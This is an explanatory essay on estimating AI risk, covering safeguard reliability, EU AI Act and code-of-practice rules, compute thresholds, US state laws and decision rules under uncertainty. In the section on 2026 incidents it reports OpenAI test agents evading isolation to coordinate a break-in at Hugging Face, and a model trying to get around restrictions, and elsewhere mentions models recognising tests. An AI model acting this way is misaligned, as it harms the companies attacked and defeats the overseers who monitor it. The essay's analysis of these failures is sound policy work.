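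The safeguards around a model are easier to quantify than the model itself, because engineers design the filters, access controls and monitoring software and can count how often they fail. If a filter misses one dangerous answer in 100 and a human reviewer misses one in 20, both miss one in 2,000, provided they don't tend to miss the same answers. Many AI safeguards haven't been in use long enough for such figures to be reliable, but more data would fix that.

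More tests of a model can narrow its estimated failure rate under the conditions tested, but they can't show why the model behaves as it does. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have had limited success so far. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety people could prove from the design, as engineers can for some parts of a nuclear plant.

### Harm that happens out of the developer's sight

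A developer can see what people type into its own chatbot, but it usually can't see everything that customers build with the model, what users do after a chat ends, or how well the intended victim of an attack is protected. These factors determine exposure, the chance of misuse and the chance that an attack succeeds, so the developer may know its model very well and still lack most of the figures for a risk estimate.

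Ziosi and colleagues divide the missing information into three kinds: where organisations use AI models, how people use the resulting products, and what harm follows. Anthropic and OpenAI have released some anonymised usage statistics, and several databases collect reports of incidents. But nobody has to contribute to these databases, and their records are hard to combine.

It is difficult to turn an incident count into a rate without knowing how many people use the product and what share of incidents they report. Suppose a database holds 50 reports of serious injury from an AI product with 100 million users. The reported rate is one injury per 2 million users, but if people report only one injury in a hundred, the true rate is one per 20,000.

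More data would help most with this gap. Compulsory reports of incidents and usage would supply the numbers of injuries and users, but would reduce privacy somewhat. However, Jackson and colleagues expect that as the baseline for crime without AI disappears, researchers may have to rely on trials with volunteers to measure uplift.

### Harms that last or have no common unit

Kaplan and Garrick's third question is how bad the consequences are. For many AI harms, the answer depends on a choice of values. Ziosi and colleagues list economic losses, deaths and injuries, the erosion of public trust, and violations of rights such as privacy. An assessor judging whether a model is acceptable overall has to weigh these against each other.

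Comparing the total harm from two AI models can require weighing one kind of harm against another, and more accurate counts of each harm don't determine the right weights. For example, one hypothetical model might contribute to two deaths and 10,000 unfair loan refusals over a year, and another to three deaths and 1,000 unfair refusals. The first does more harm if one death counts as much as fewer than 9,000 refusals, and the second does if it counts as much as more than 9,000.

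Some safety engineers accept a new risk if they have reduced another by at least as much. This works for two risks of death on the same railway. For AI, it would let a developer offset discrimination with better protection against fraud, and someone would have to decide how much protection against fraud makes up for a given amount of discrimination. Ziosi and colleagues also leave open whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to make the whole model unacceptable.

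Permanent harm is also hard to quantify because its estimated size depends on how much people care about the future. Economists often reduce later losses by a fixed percentage a year, called the discount rate. A permanent loss of $1 billion a year is equivalent to a loss of about $33 billion today at a rate of 3%, and $100 billion at 1%. Money is also a poor measure of some permanent harms, such as lasting damage to social structures, culture and human relationships. Uuk and colleagues group these harms under "irreversible change", one of their 13 categories of systemic risk.

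Uuk and colleagues add that systemic risks from AI tend to build up gradually and rarely have a single source. An analyst can't count a slow loss of trust in the news the way they would count explosions per year, because it doesn't happen on a particular date. Surveys could usefully track the decline, but they wouldn't show how much of it was due to AI.

### Estimates from the companies being judged

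Developers hold most of the test results, usage records and incident logs, and a high risk estimate could delay a product they want to sell. This conflict of interest can distort every input to the estimate, even if nobody lies. For example, a developer might ask five teams for honest estimates of a risk, where about two-thirds of such estimates fall within a factor of three of the true value. If the developer publishes only the lowest estimate, it will typically be less than a third of the true value.

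Outside assessors are the usual remedy, but Ziosi and colleagues cite research showing that many "external" audits were only partly external. The developer chose and paid the auditor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Financial auditing has long had the same conflict of interest. Assessors who can see only a model's answers also find fewer problems than those who can examine its internals or training data.

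A developer has reasons to report high risk estimates as well as low ones. Publicity about a model's dangerous abilities can attract customers and investors, and a company that hides a problem may face lawsuits later. Its reports may therefore exaggerate abilities as well as understate risks. Giving the developer more data wouldn't remove either bias, but giving independent researchers access to its existing data could reduce both.

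### The 2026 incidents as a check

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents also gained access to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and to a user's account on another service (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

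The agents didn't go wrong independently, so the attack is a real case of the shared failures that Nagaraj and Lee modelled. It also fits two of the EU code's four categories, cyber offence and loss of control, so an analyst who estimated each category separately would have had to decide where to count it.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the attack had first appeared in May, and Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced the alarm to the agents' improvised message board but decided not to stop the test. In an event tree, the alarm would count as a success and the staff's response as a failure. A risk model that included only the alarm's reliability would have missed the failed response.

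The review of the incident illustrates the problem of independence. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the first signs in May and the alarm in June. But Redwood Research states that the reviewers took no payment from OpenAI, and METR credits the company with sharing more data than it had to, which made the findings stronger. OpenAI published its own account of the earlier warnings. It also concluded that its safeguards must stay ahead of its systems' abilities, and that this may sometimes mean slowing the growth of those abilities.

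In its published assessments, Anthropic gives an overall rating, in words rather than numbers, for "alignment risk", the risk that a model does serious harm through its own actions and not because a user wanted it to. Its report on Claude Opus 4.6 called the risk of sabotage by the model "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 also used the phrase "very low".

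| Model | Date in 2026 | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February | Very low but not negligible |
| Opus 4.8 | May | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| Sonnet 5 | June | Very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| Opus 5 | July | Very low |

Anthropic judged the risk to be higher than before Mythos Preview, but the label stayed the same, so readers couldn't tell whether the risk had grown by a tenth or tenfold. Intelligence agencies have long known about this problem. In 1951, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what probability they had meant when they jointly called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

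The Opus 5 assessment reports that, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored from the model's use inside the company, the model tried to get around restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. At that rate, 10 million outputs could still include up to 1,000 attempts. To estimate the risk, an analyst would also need to know how many attempts would succeed and what damage they would do.

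Several of the ratings also depend on earlier ones. Anthropic rated Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that it had already rated "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 made a similar comparison with Mythos Preview. This is a reasonable way to save effort, since it is easier to judge which of two models is more dangerous than how dangerous either is. But if the first rating was too low, the later ones are likely to be too low as well. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the "very low" verdict goes further than the evidence, partly because models may recognise tests and because the judges grading them are similar AI models. Mowshowitz had already warned in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic's process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for Opus 5.

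The Hugging Face attack doesn't prove Anthropic's ratings wrong, because the agents belonged to OpenAI and the ratings concern catastrophes, not break-ins. Forecasts of smaller events would have been easier to check. If, in January, one person had put the chance of a developer's agents breaking into an outside company during 2026 at 1%, and another had put it at 20%, the July attack would have favored the second forecast by a factor of 20. A rating of "very low" can't be scored this way because it doesn't state a probability.

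### What nuclear power and aviation had at the start

Nuclear power and aviation also began without failure records, and Touzet and colleagues attribute part of both industries' later safety improvements to risk modelling. On this view, AI is simply new, and its risk estimates will improve as those industries' estimates did.

The nuclear example gives some support to quantification, because an early estimate of meltdown risk proved fairly accurate despite little experience of such accidents. In 1975, when American power reactors had run for a few hundred years in total, Norman Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor core would melt once in 20,000 years of operation. The world's reactors have now run for about 20,000 years in total, and five cores have melted in the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one every 4,000 years, or around five times the estimated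 rate. This isn't a strict test, because Chernobyl's design was very different from those the team had studied.

Rasmussen's team had advantages that AI assessors lack. It had failure rates for many reactor parts because other power stations had used similar pumps, pipes and valves for decades. The laws of physics limited what a reactor could do. A reactor also changed little over the years, so an estimate made in 1975 was still useful in 1985.

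Aviation engineers learned largely from crashes. In 1954, two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air within three months of each other, killing 56 people. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked. The finding was useful for every pressurised aircraft, and the cause of a crash didn't change while engineers studied it.

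AI developers could learn in a similar way from fairly frequent failures that do limited damage. The agents in the Hugging Face attack exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, a fuller record than most crash investigators get. But a lesson from one model may not hold for the next, because retraining can remove a fault or bring it back. Trial and error also does not work for a global or permanent catastrophe, because people would have to survive several of them to build up a record.

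The comparison with older industries works best for the equipment and people around a model. Filters, access controls, alarms and the staff who respond to them can keep working much as before when the model changes, and developers can test them every week with staged attacks. If OpenAI had run such drills, it could have known before June how often its staff stopped a test when the alarm was real.

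## What the law asks developers to measure

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose AI models in the EU to assess those models' systemic risks. The Act defines risk in terms of probability, but no article requires these companies to state a probability as a number. The EU's code of practice for complying with the Act accepts a word such as "moderate" instead.

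### Definitions without numbers

The European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces the Act's definitions, including that of risk as the combination of "the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity ...". These two parts correspond to Kaplan and Garrick's second and third questions. The Act doesn't specify how to combine them, so a developer could multiply them to get expected loss, despite that measure's drawbacks.

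Article 3(65) defines systemic risk separately, with three conditions. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market because the models reach many people or foreseeably damage health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", for example from a model to hundreds of companies that build products on it. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" is the closest the definition comes to a likelihood, and a lawyer could apply it to a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000.

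High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as the industry advances. A model that can help a novice make a nerve agent might be among the best in the world in 2026 but far behind its competitors by 2028. It would then no longer have high-impact capabilities in this sense, even though it could help the novice just as much as before.

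Lawyers also disagree about which harms count. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, argues that an early draft of the EU's code of practice confused which models the law covers with which risks developers must assess. According to the letter, capability determines whether the law covers a model, and the developer of a covered model must then assess all the systemic risks it poses to society. This reading fits the Act's references to fundamental rights and society, but the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" favour a narrower one, because many weaker models can also discriminate or spread falsehoods.

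Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by attacking them as a hostile user would. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against intruders. The testing methods must reflect the state of the art, but the article doesn't specify them or set a maximum acceptable level of risk.

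### Compute, capability and risk

Capabilities are hard to measure, so Article 51 uses something easier to count. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. For a typical language model, engineers estimate this total, known as training compute, with a rule of thumb:

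$$C \approx 6ND.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, it is trained on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it needs $1.02 \times 10^{25}$ and the presumption applies, although the extra two trillion tokens alone are unlikely to make a safe model dangerous.

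The count has practical advantages. A developer knows it roughly before training starts, and two engineers who calculate it honestly will get similar answers, which is rarely true of risk estimates. The developer can also contest the presumption, and the Commission can change the threshold.

Training compute is only a proxy for capability. A developer who finds a better training method can get the same abilities with less compute, and Hacker and colleagues note that such advances had undermined the threshold before it was properly in use. Capability is also only a proxy for risk, which depends on who uses a model, how well its safeguards work and what it connects to. Hacker and colleagues point out that the threshold may miss a small AI system built deep into critical infrastructure and catch a large model that hardly anyone relies on. According to *Recital 110* in the Act's preamble, systemic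 risk grows with both a model's capabilities and its reach, but training compute doesn't measure reach.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes adding a second trigger, based on benchmarks of how safely a model behaves. This would help distinguish a model that refuses dangerous requests from an equally capable one that doesn't. It would still leave out users, victims and defences.

### A biology model below the line

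ESM3, a family of AI models that design proteins, shows that compute can be a poor guide to risk. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) compare these abilities with the seven steps of a biological attack, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier, including design and weaponisation. Their ratings are subjective, using terms such as "realistic possibility", and no experiment supports them. An attacker would still need materials and a laboratory.

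Qureshi and colleagues put ESM3's training compute at $1.07 \times 10^{24}$ operations, about a tenth of the threshold. They give this figure for the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download. However, the rule of thumb gives only about $6.5 \times 10^{21}$ operations for a model of that size trained on their figure of 771 billion tokens. The higher figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, training the smallest version, the one that worries them most, took less than a thousandth of the threshold.

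Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission may still designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. The criteria for this decision, in Annex XIII, mention biological sequences as a type of input and output. But the model must first count as "general-purpose", and the Commission's non-binding guidelines suggest that this requires more than $10^{23}$ training operations and an ability to generate language. ESM3 generates proteins rather than language, so Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate it at present. They recommend designation as the easiest short-term remedy, preferably together with new guidelines.

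Designation would be open to challenge, because ESM3 is outstanding at biology but can't write an email, so its capabilities are hard to equate with those of the best general-purpose models. The Commission would probably have to rely on the model's impact instead. Qureshi and colleagues also suggest amending the Act so that a dangerous specialist model could qualify without being general-purpose. An amendment would take longer but address the problem more directly.

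### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how a developer can meet the duties in Article 55. Independent experts led the drafting. Signing is voluntary, and following the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Most leading Western developers signed at least its chapter on safety and security, but Meta refused.

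Under that chapter, a developer must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For weapons and cyberattacks, the code covers uplift, including whether a model "significantly" lowers the barriers for attackers, but sets no threshold for "significantly". The developer must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society.

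For each risk, the developer writes scenarios and then models the risk, which means setting out the pathways by which harm could happen. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* considers this a major advance, because companies often skip risk modelling. Under Measure 3.4, the developer must then "estimate the probability and severity of harm for the systemic risk". The same measure states that estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", and gives three examples:

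| Format | The code's example |
|---|---|
| Qualitative score | "moderate" or "critical" |
| Qualitative matrix | "probability: unlikely" x "impact: high" |
| Quantitative matrix | "X-Y%" x "X-Y EUR damage" |

A developer who writes "probability: unlikely" has therefore estimated a probability as far as the code is concerned.

The developer must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods to model and estimate risk. The code's glossary defines state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that developers of such models accept as best at the time. A developer may use a less advanced method only if it can conclusively rule out the risk.

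This could become a demanding standard. If quantitative risk models such as SaferAI's are at the forefront of research, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, could argue that describing a risk only as "moderate" isn't good enough. The developer could reply that the code gives that word as an example. The AI Office would have a stronger case against the reasoning behind the word, since the duty to use advanced methods applies however the developer expresses the result.

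### Who decides what is acceptable

The developer must next decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. For the four named risks, Measure 4.1 requires it to define "systemic risk tiers" in terms of the model's capabilities. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer may also use risk estimates to define a tier, but doesn't have to.

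The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares companies' safety frameworks with the code, summarises Measure 4.1 as a duty to set "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk". That is stricter than the code's wording, under which a developer can set measurable thresholds for what its model can do and explain in words why the resulting risk is acceptable.

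For example, a company might define three tiers for cyber offence, based on whether its model can complete attacks that would take an expert an hour, a day or a week. Tests place the model in the second tier. The company then models several kinds of attack, rates the risk that remains with its safeguards in place as "moderate", and explains why it accepts moderate risks. If the tests and the explanation are sound, the company could follow the code without stating any probabilities.

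The company must also include a safety margin to allow for tests that miss some of the model's abilities, improvements after the assessment, and users who get around the safeguards. Chemical regulators publish default assessment factors, but the code requires only a margin that is "appropriate".

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose their own acceptable level of risk but must fix it in advance. This at least makes it harder to change the level after seeing the results. If a risk isn't acceptable, the developer must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again, and it may have to withdraw a model already on sale. Hacker and colleagues report that some scholars worry about "risk theatre", in which such duties create an appearance of control but leave the risks uncertain.

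The code also lets developers treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" if, among other conditions, it scores no higher than an earlier "safe reference model" on relevant benchmarks. This reduces some of their duties, such as publishing summaries of their reports. But the reference model may never have gone through the code's full assessment, because a model that was on the market before July 2025 can qualify if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

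The code also requires some information that would improve later estimates. Developers must forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached, and they may give the forecast as a probability distribution. The AI Office can later check whether these forecasts were accurate, which it can't do with a label like "moderate". Developers must also report serious incidents, within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. Over several years, these reports could supply part of the record of failures that AI risk models lack.

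### Measuring harm to fundamental rights

The AI Act also protects fundamental rights such as privacy, free expression and a fair trial. Some legal scholars consider it a contradiction to measure the value of a right. In their view, a government that denies someone a fair trial has broken the law, and it can't make up for this by giving a thousand other people faster trials. In 2021, the Commission concluded that it couldn't express the Act's effects on fundamental rights in money. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) adds that some AI harms are too uncertain for anyone to calculate, and that choosing which risks to count means choosing whose interests matter most.

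Gasiola and colleagues reply that courts already make such measurements. Judges have to decide how serious an interference with a right is before deciding whether it is proportionate. They also award damages, as when an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. Where money is a poor measure, an assessor can still rank harms by severity.

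Ranking is a good answer to the claim that nobody can compare violations of rights, but it is less helpful for combining severity with probability. Suppose one system has a 10% chance of causing a serious harm and another has a 25% chance of causing a minor one. If a minor harm scores 1 and a serious harm 3, the first system is riskier, by 0.3 to 0.25. If a serious harm scores 2, the second is riskier, by 0.25 to 0.2. Both scales rank the harms in the same order, so the ranking alone isn't enough to determine which system is riskier.

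Gasiola and colleagues find that the Act partly avoids this problem by considering severity first. For example, it bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, regardless of how likely the technology is to harm any one person. Probability matters later, when a developer argues that a system in a sensitive field poses little risk in practice. The GDPR's impact assessments can work in a similar way.

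### Risk hacking

Gasiola and colleagues see room for "risk hacking" at that later stage. Their warning concerns AI systems with particular uses, which the Act regulates separately from general-purpose models. For example, a system for screening job applicants normally counts as "high-risk" and has to meet strict requirements. Under Article 6(3), however, its provider can remove it from that class by concluding that it poses no significant risk. This saves the provider a lot of work, and the Act doesn't prescribe a method for reaching the conclusion.

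A provider can get a low risk figure by measuring risk over a small unit, such as a single conversation. If a chatbot has a 1 in a million chance of harming someone in each conversation, its provider can truthfully call that probability tiny. But with 10 million conversations a year, the provider should expect about ten harms, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%.

Another way to understate risk is to collect little data. A provider that has seen no harm may report a probability of zero, and the less data it collects, the less likely it is to see harm. By the rule of three, 300 applications without a discriminatory decision are still compatible with a rate of up to 1%. At that rate, a system that screens 100,000 people could discriminate against 1,000 of them. The provider could also report the lower end of an uncertain range where a cautious assessor would use the upper end.

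Gasiola and colleagues describe an incentive and don't claim to have found a company acting on it. They suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, which would make a convenient choice easier to spot. A regulator could go further by prescribing the unit, such as expected harms per year across all users, and requiring an upper bound.

The compute threshold is less vulnerable to this kind of manipulation, because a developer can't change the number of operations by reinterpreting probability. But the developer can still stop training just below the threshold. The code's tiers are more vulnerable, because the developer chooses both the tiers and many of the tests that show whether a model has reached them.

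### State laws in America

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

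When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, it set a slightly higher casualty threshold than California's. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 appears to follow the same approach, specifying the size of harm but not its probability.

| Law | Size of harm | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No figure | No figure |
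| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | No figure |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | No figure |
| RAISE Act as amended | Close to California's | No figure |

A stated size makes it clearer which scenarios developers have to consider, but it leaves out some large harms. If criminals used a model to rob 3,000 small companies of $1 million each in separate attacks, the total would be $3 billion, yet no single incident would come near the limit. Slow harms, such as a gradual loss of trust in the news, don't count either. And because the laws set no probability, two developers could estimate the chance of the same catastrophe at 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, and neither could tell from the text whether the risk it had estimated was too high. Several researchers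 have proposed limits that specify both size and probability, but none of these laws includes one.

SB 53 also starts with a compute threshold, set at $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's. Its main duties apply to developers above that threshold with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework that includes how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and they must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They choose their own capability thresholds, but the law requires them to follow the framework they publish.

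### The numbers that developers publish

The Future of Life Institute's comparison covers eight developers and lists safety frameworks from five of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some of these frameworks contain figures, but not for the probability of a catastrophe.

OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The definition includes no probability, and its threshold is far above the threshold in California's SB 53. A company that planned only for harms this large would overlook many that SB 53 covers.

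xAI's 2025 framework does set a rate, with a target of answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries in tests, such as questions about making weapons. This is easy to check, but it isn't a probability of harm. If each rewording of a question independently had a 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 versions would succeed 64% of the time. The risk would then depend on how many people try and whether the answer is enough to build a weapon.

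Anthropic's reports contain many test scores and rates of misbehaviour, but they lack figures for some of the steps between the model's behaviour and the harm. Readers therefore can't convert the company's "very low" ratings into probabilities.

EU officials may see more than the public. Under the code, developers send the AI Office a full report with their risk estimates, test results and reasons for going ahead. They have to publish a summary only if doing so is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive details.

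### Enforcement

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine their developers until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The Commission will usually start by asking a developer for information, such as its test results and risk assessments, and can fine the developer for incomplete or misleading answers. If the documents aren't enough, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

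By early October 2026, the Commission had held these powers for only two months, too short a time to judge how it will use them. If it uses its first detailed requests to ask developers how they arrived at "moderate" and what evidence would have changed the answer, they will have a reason to build proper risk models. If it only checks that every section of a report is complete, the wording of the code will let them carry on much as before.

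California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. An early dispute over the law concerned how to read a company's own framework. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as "high" risk for cyberattacks, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required extra safeguards to prevent the model from acting on its own against human wishes. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

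## Making decisions without reliable probabilities

Governments have to decide whether to permit an AI system even when nobody can say how likely it is to cause a disaster. US agencies have based major regulations on cost-benefit analysis since 1981. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) explains that the usual techniques work only if analysts can estimate probabilities with reasonable confidence. Other decision rules need less information.

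Suppose that releasing an AI system would benefit society by 10 units but might cause a disaster that costs 10,000. Experts agree only that the probability of disaster, $p$, is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. Delaying until better safeguards exist would bring a benefit of 4 and no risk of disaster. The expected value of release is

$$10 - 10{,}000p,$$

which is +9.9 at the lowest probability and −90 at the highest. It equals 4, the value of delay, when $p$ is 6 in 10,000.

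A decision-maker therefore doesn't need to know $p$ exactly. If the evidence shows that $p$ is at most 3 in 10,000, release is worth at least 7 and is the better choice. If $p$ is at least 1 in 1,000, release is worth 0 at best, and delay is better. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this breakeven analysis and recommends it where uncertainty is "bounded", meaning that the probability or the size of the harm has known limits. But bounds can be hard to get. By the rule of three, 5,000 trials without harm would put $p$ below 6 in 10,000, but the release of a system can't be repeated in 5,000 independent trials.

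### What each rule recommends

In the example, the breakeven point lies inside the experts' range, so the choice may depend on the decision rule.

The most familiar rule is to make a best guess at $p$ and compare expected values, which depend on the average probability. If an analyst considers each tenfold band of the range equally likely, the average is about 14 in 10,000, which favours delay. The midpoint of the range, counting in powers of ten, is only about 3 in 10,000, which would favour release, but she shouldn't use it because the high end of the range pulls the average well above it. If she considers every probability in the range equally likely, the average is about 50 in 10,000, and the case for delay is stronger still. Sunstein considers such assumptions arbitrary, because someone who knows nothing about the probabilities has no reason to think them equal.

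Maximin compares only the worst outcomes. Release could end in a net loss of 9,990, while delay yields a net gain of 4 whatever happens, so delay is the maximin choice. Maximin needs no probabilities, so evidence about $p$ cannot change that choice, even if it showed that the chance of disaster was one in a trillion.

In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a less extreme rule, maxmin expected utility. The decision-maker calculates each option's expected value for every probability she takes seriously, then picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Release scores −90 and delay scores 4, so she would again choose delay. Unlike under maximin, she would choose release if new evidence brought the upper limit on $p$ below 6 in 10,000.

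Minimax regret measures how much better the other option would have been, and picks the option whose maximum regret is smaller. If $p$ is 1 in 100, releasing the system is 94 units worse than delaying. If $p$ is 1 in 100,000, delaying is 5.9 units worse than releasing. The rule therefore again picks delay. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) shows how this works for a doctor who must either monitor a patient or treat a disease that the patient may not have. In a choice of this form, the doctor only has to check whether the midpoint of the probability range is above or below the breakeven point.

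The rules agree here because the upper limit is so high. They diverge when it falls:

| Rule | What it needs | $p$ at most 1 in 100 | At most 1 in 1,000 | At most 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, using the midpoint | One probability | Delay | Release | Release |
| Maximin | The worst outcomes | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| Maxmin expected utility | A set of probabilities | Delay | Delay | Release |
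| Minimax regret | A set of probabilities | Delay | Release | Release |

In the 1 in 1,000 column, release could be worth as little as 0, so maxmin expected utility rejects it. Minimax regret accepts it because releasing could turn out at most 4 units worse than delaying, while delaying could turn out as much as 5.9 units worse than releasing. A regulator who thinks harm to bystanders matters more than a missed benefit has a reason to prefer maxmin expected utility.

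Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision-making for long-term planning. Analysts test a plan against many scenarios, find the conditions in which it fails, and change the plan to cope with them. They need a model that can run the scenarios and a standard for which outcomes are tolerable. In the example, full release fails badly at the high end of the experts' probability range, so analysts would look for a third option. Suppose a limited release would bring a benefit of 6 and cap the possible loss at 100. Its expected value is between 5 and 6 throughout the range, so it beats delay at every probability the experts consider possible. Analysts using maximin would still reject it, because it could end in a net loss of 94.

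Searching for better options is the most useful part of this method, but a limited release may not limit the loss if someone steals the model or it escapes its controls. In *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, Pilditch (2024) also raises the concern that organisations were using language models for this kind of planning with little evidence that the models did it well.

### Disasters missing from the list

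All these rules require a list of the possible outcomes. Dominitz and Manski describe earlier research that used minimax regret to compare climate policies under six climate models. They see no reason to think any of the six is correct, so the true regret could be larger than any of them implies.

They suggest adding a "residual" possibility, much like Kaplan and Garrick's "other" scenario, and giving every possibility a weight between 0 and 1 for how seriously to take it. The weights aren't probabilities and don't have to add up to 1. The decision-maker multiplies each regret by its weight and then applies minimax regret as before. For example, the rule favours release when $p$ is at most 1 in 1,000. If an unforeseen problem could make release up to 100 units worse than delay, and the regulator gives this a weight of 0.1, the weighted regret is 10. This is more than the 5.9 for delay, so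 she should delay. With a weight of 0.05, the weighted regret is 5, so she should release.

This makes the role of unforeseen harm explicit, but the answer now depends on two figures, 100 and 0.1, for which there may be no evidence. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may find the weight hard to choose.

Carpenter and colleagues propose writing scenarios to find unforeseen harms and having a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate each scenario's probability and cost. There is a precedent for costing an event that has never happened. In 2024, a US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. But the programme specified the bomb's size and the wind direction, and underwriters would need equally definite details to cost an AI scenario.

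### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is the best-known alternative to calculating expected values. Its weak form appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. The declaration rejects "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The regulator in the example could therefore delay the release without first proving that $p$ is above 6 in 10,000. The weak form permits her to act but doesn't specify how much caution is enough.

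The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something risky. According to the UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature, an activity "should not proceed" if people don't fully understand its potential adverse effects. A developer who could say only that $p$ is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 would have to wait.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that precaution is a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. It quotes small island states' warning about waiting for proof, made during the 1991 climate negotiations: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." But in 2006, a World Trade Organization panel noted that lawyers still disagreed about whether precaution was such a principle. In 2010, the International Court of Justice declined to treat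 precaution as reversing the burden of proof in a dispute over pulp mills. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* accepts that reversing the burden of proof doesn't yet have enough international support.

### Sunstein's case for avoiding the worst outcome

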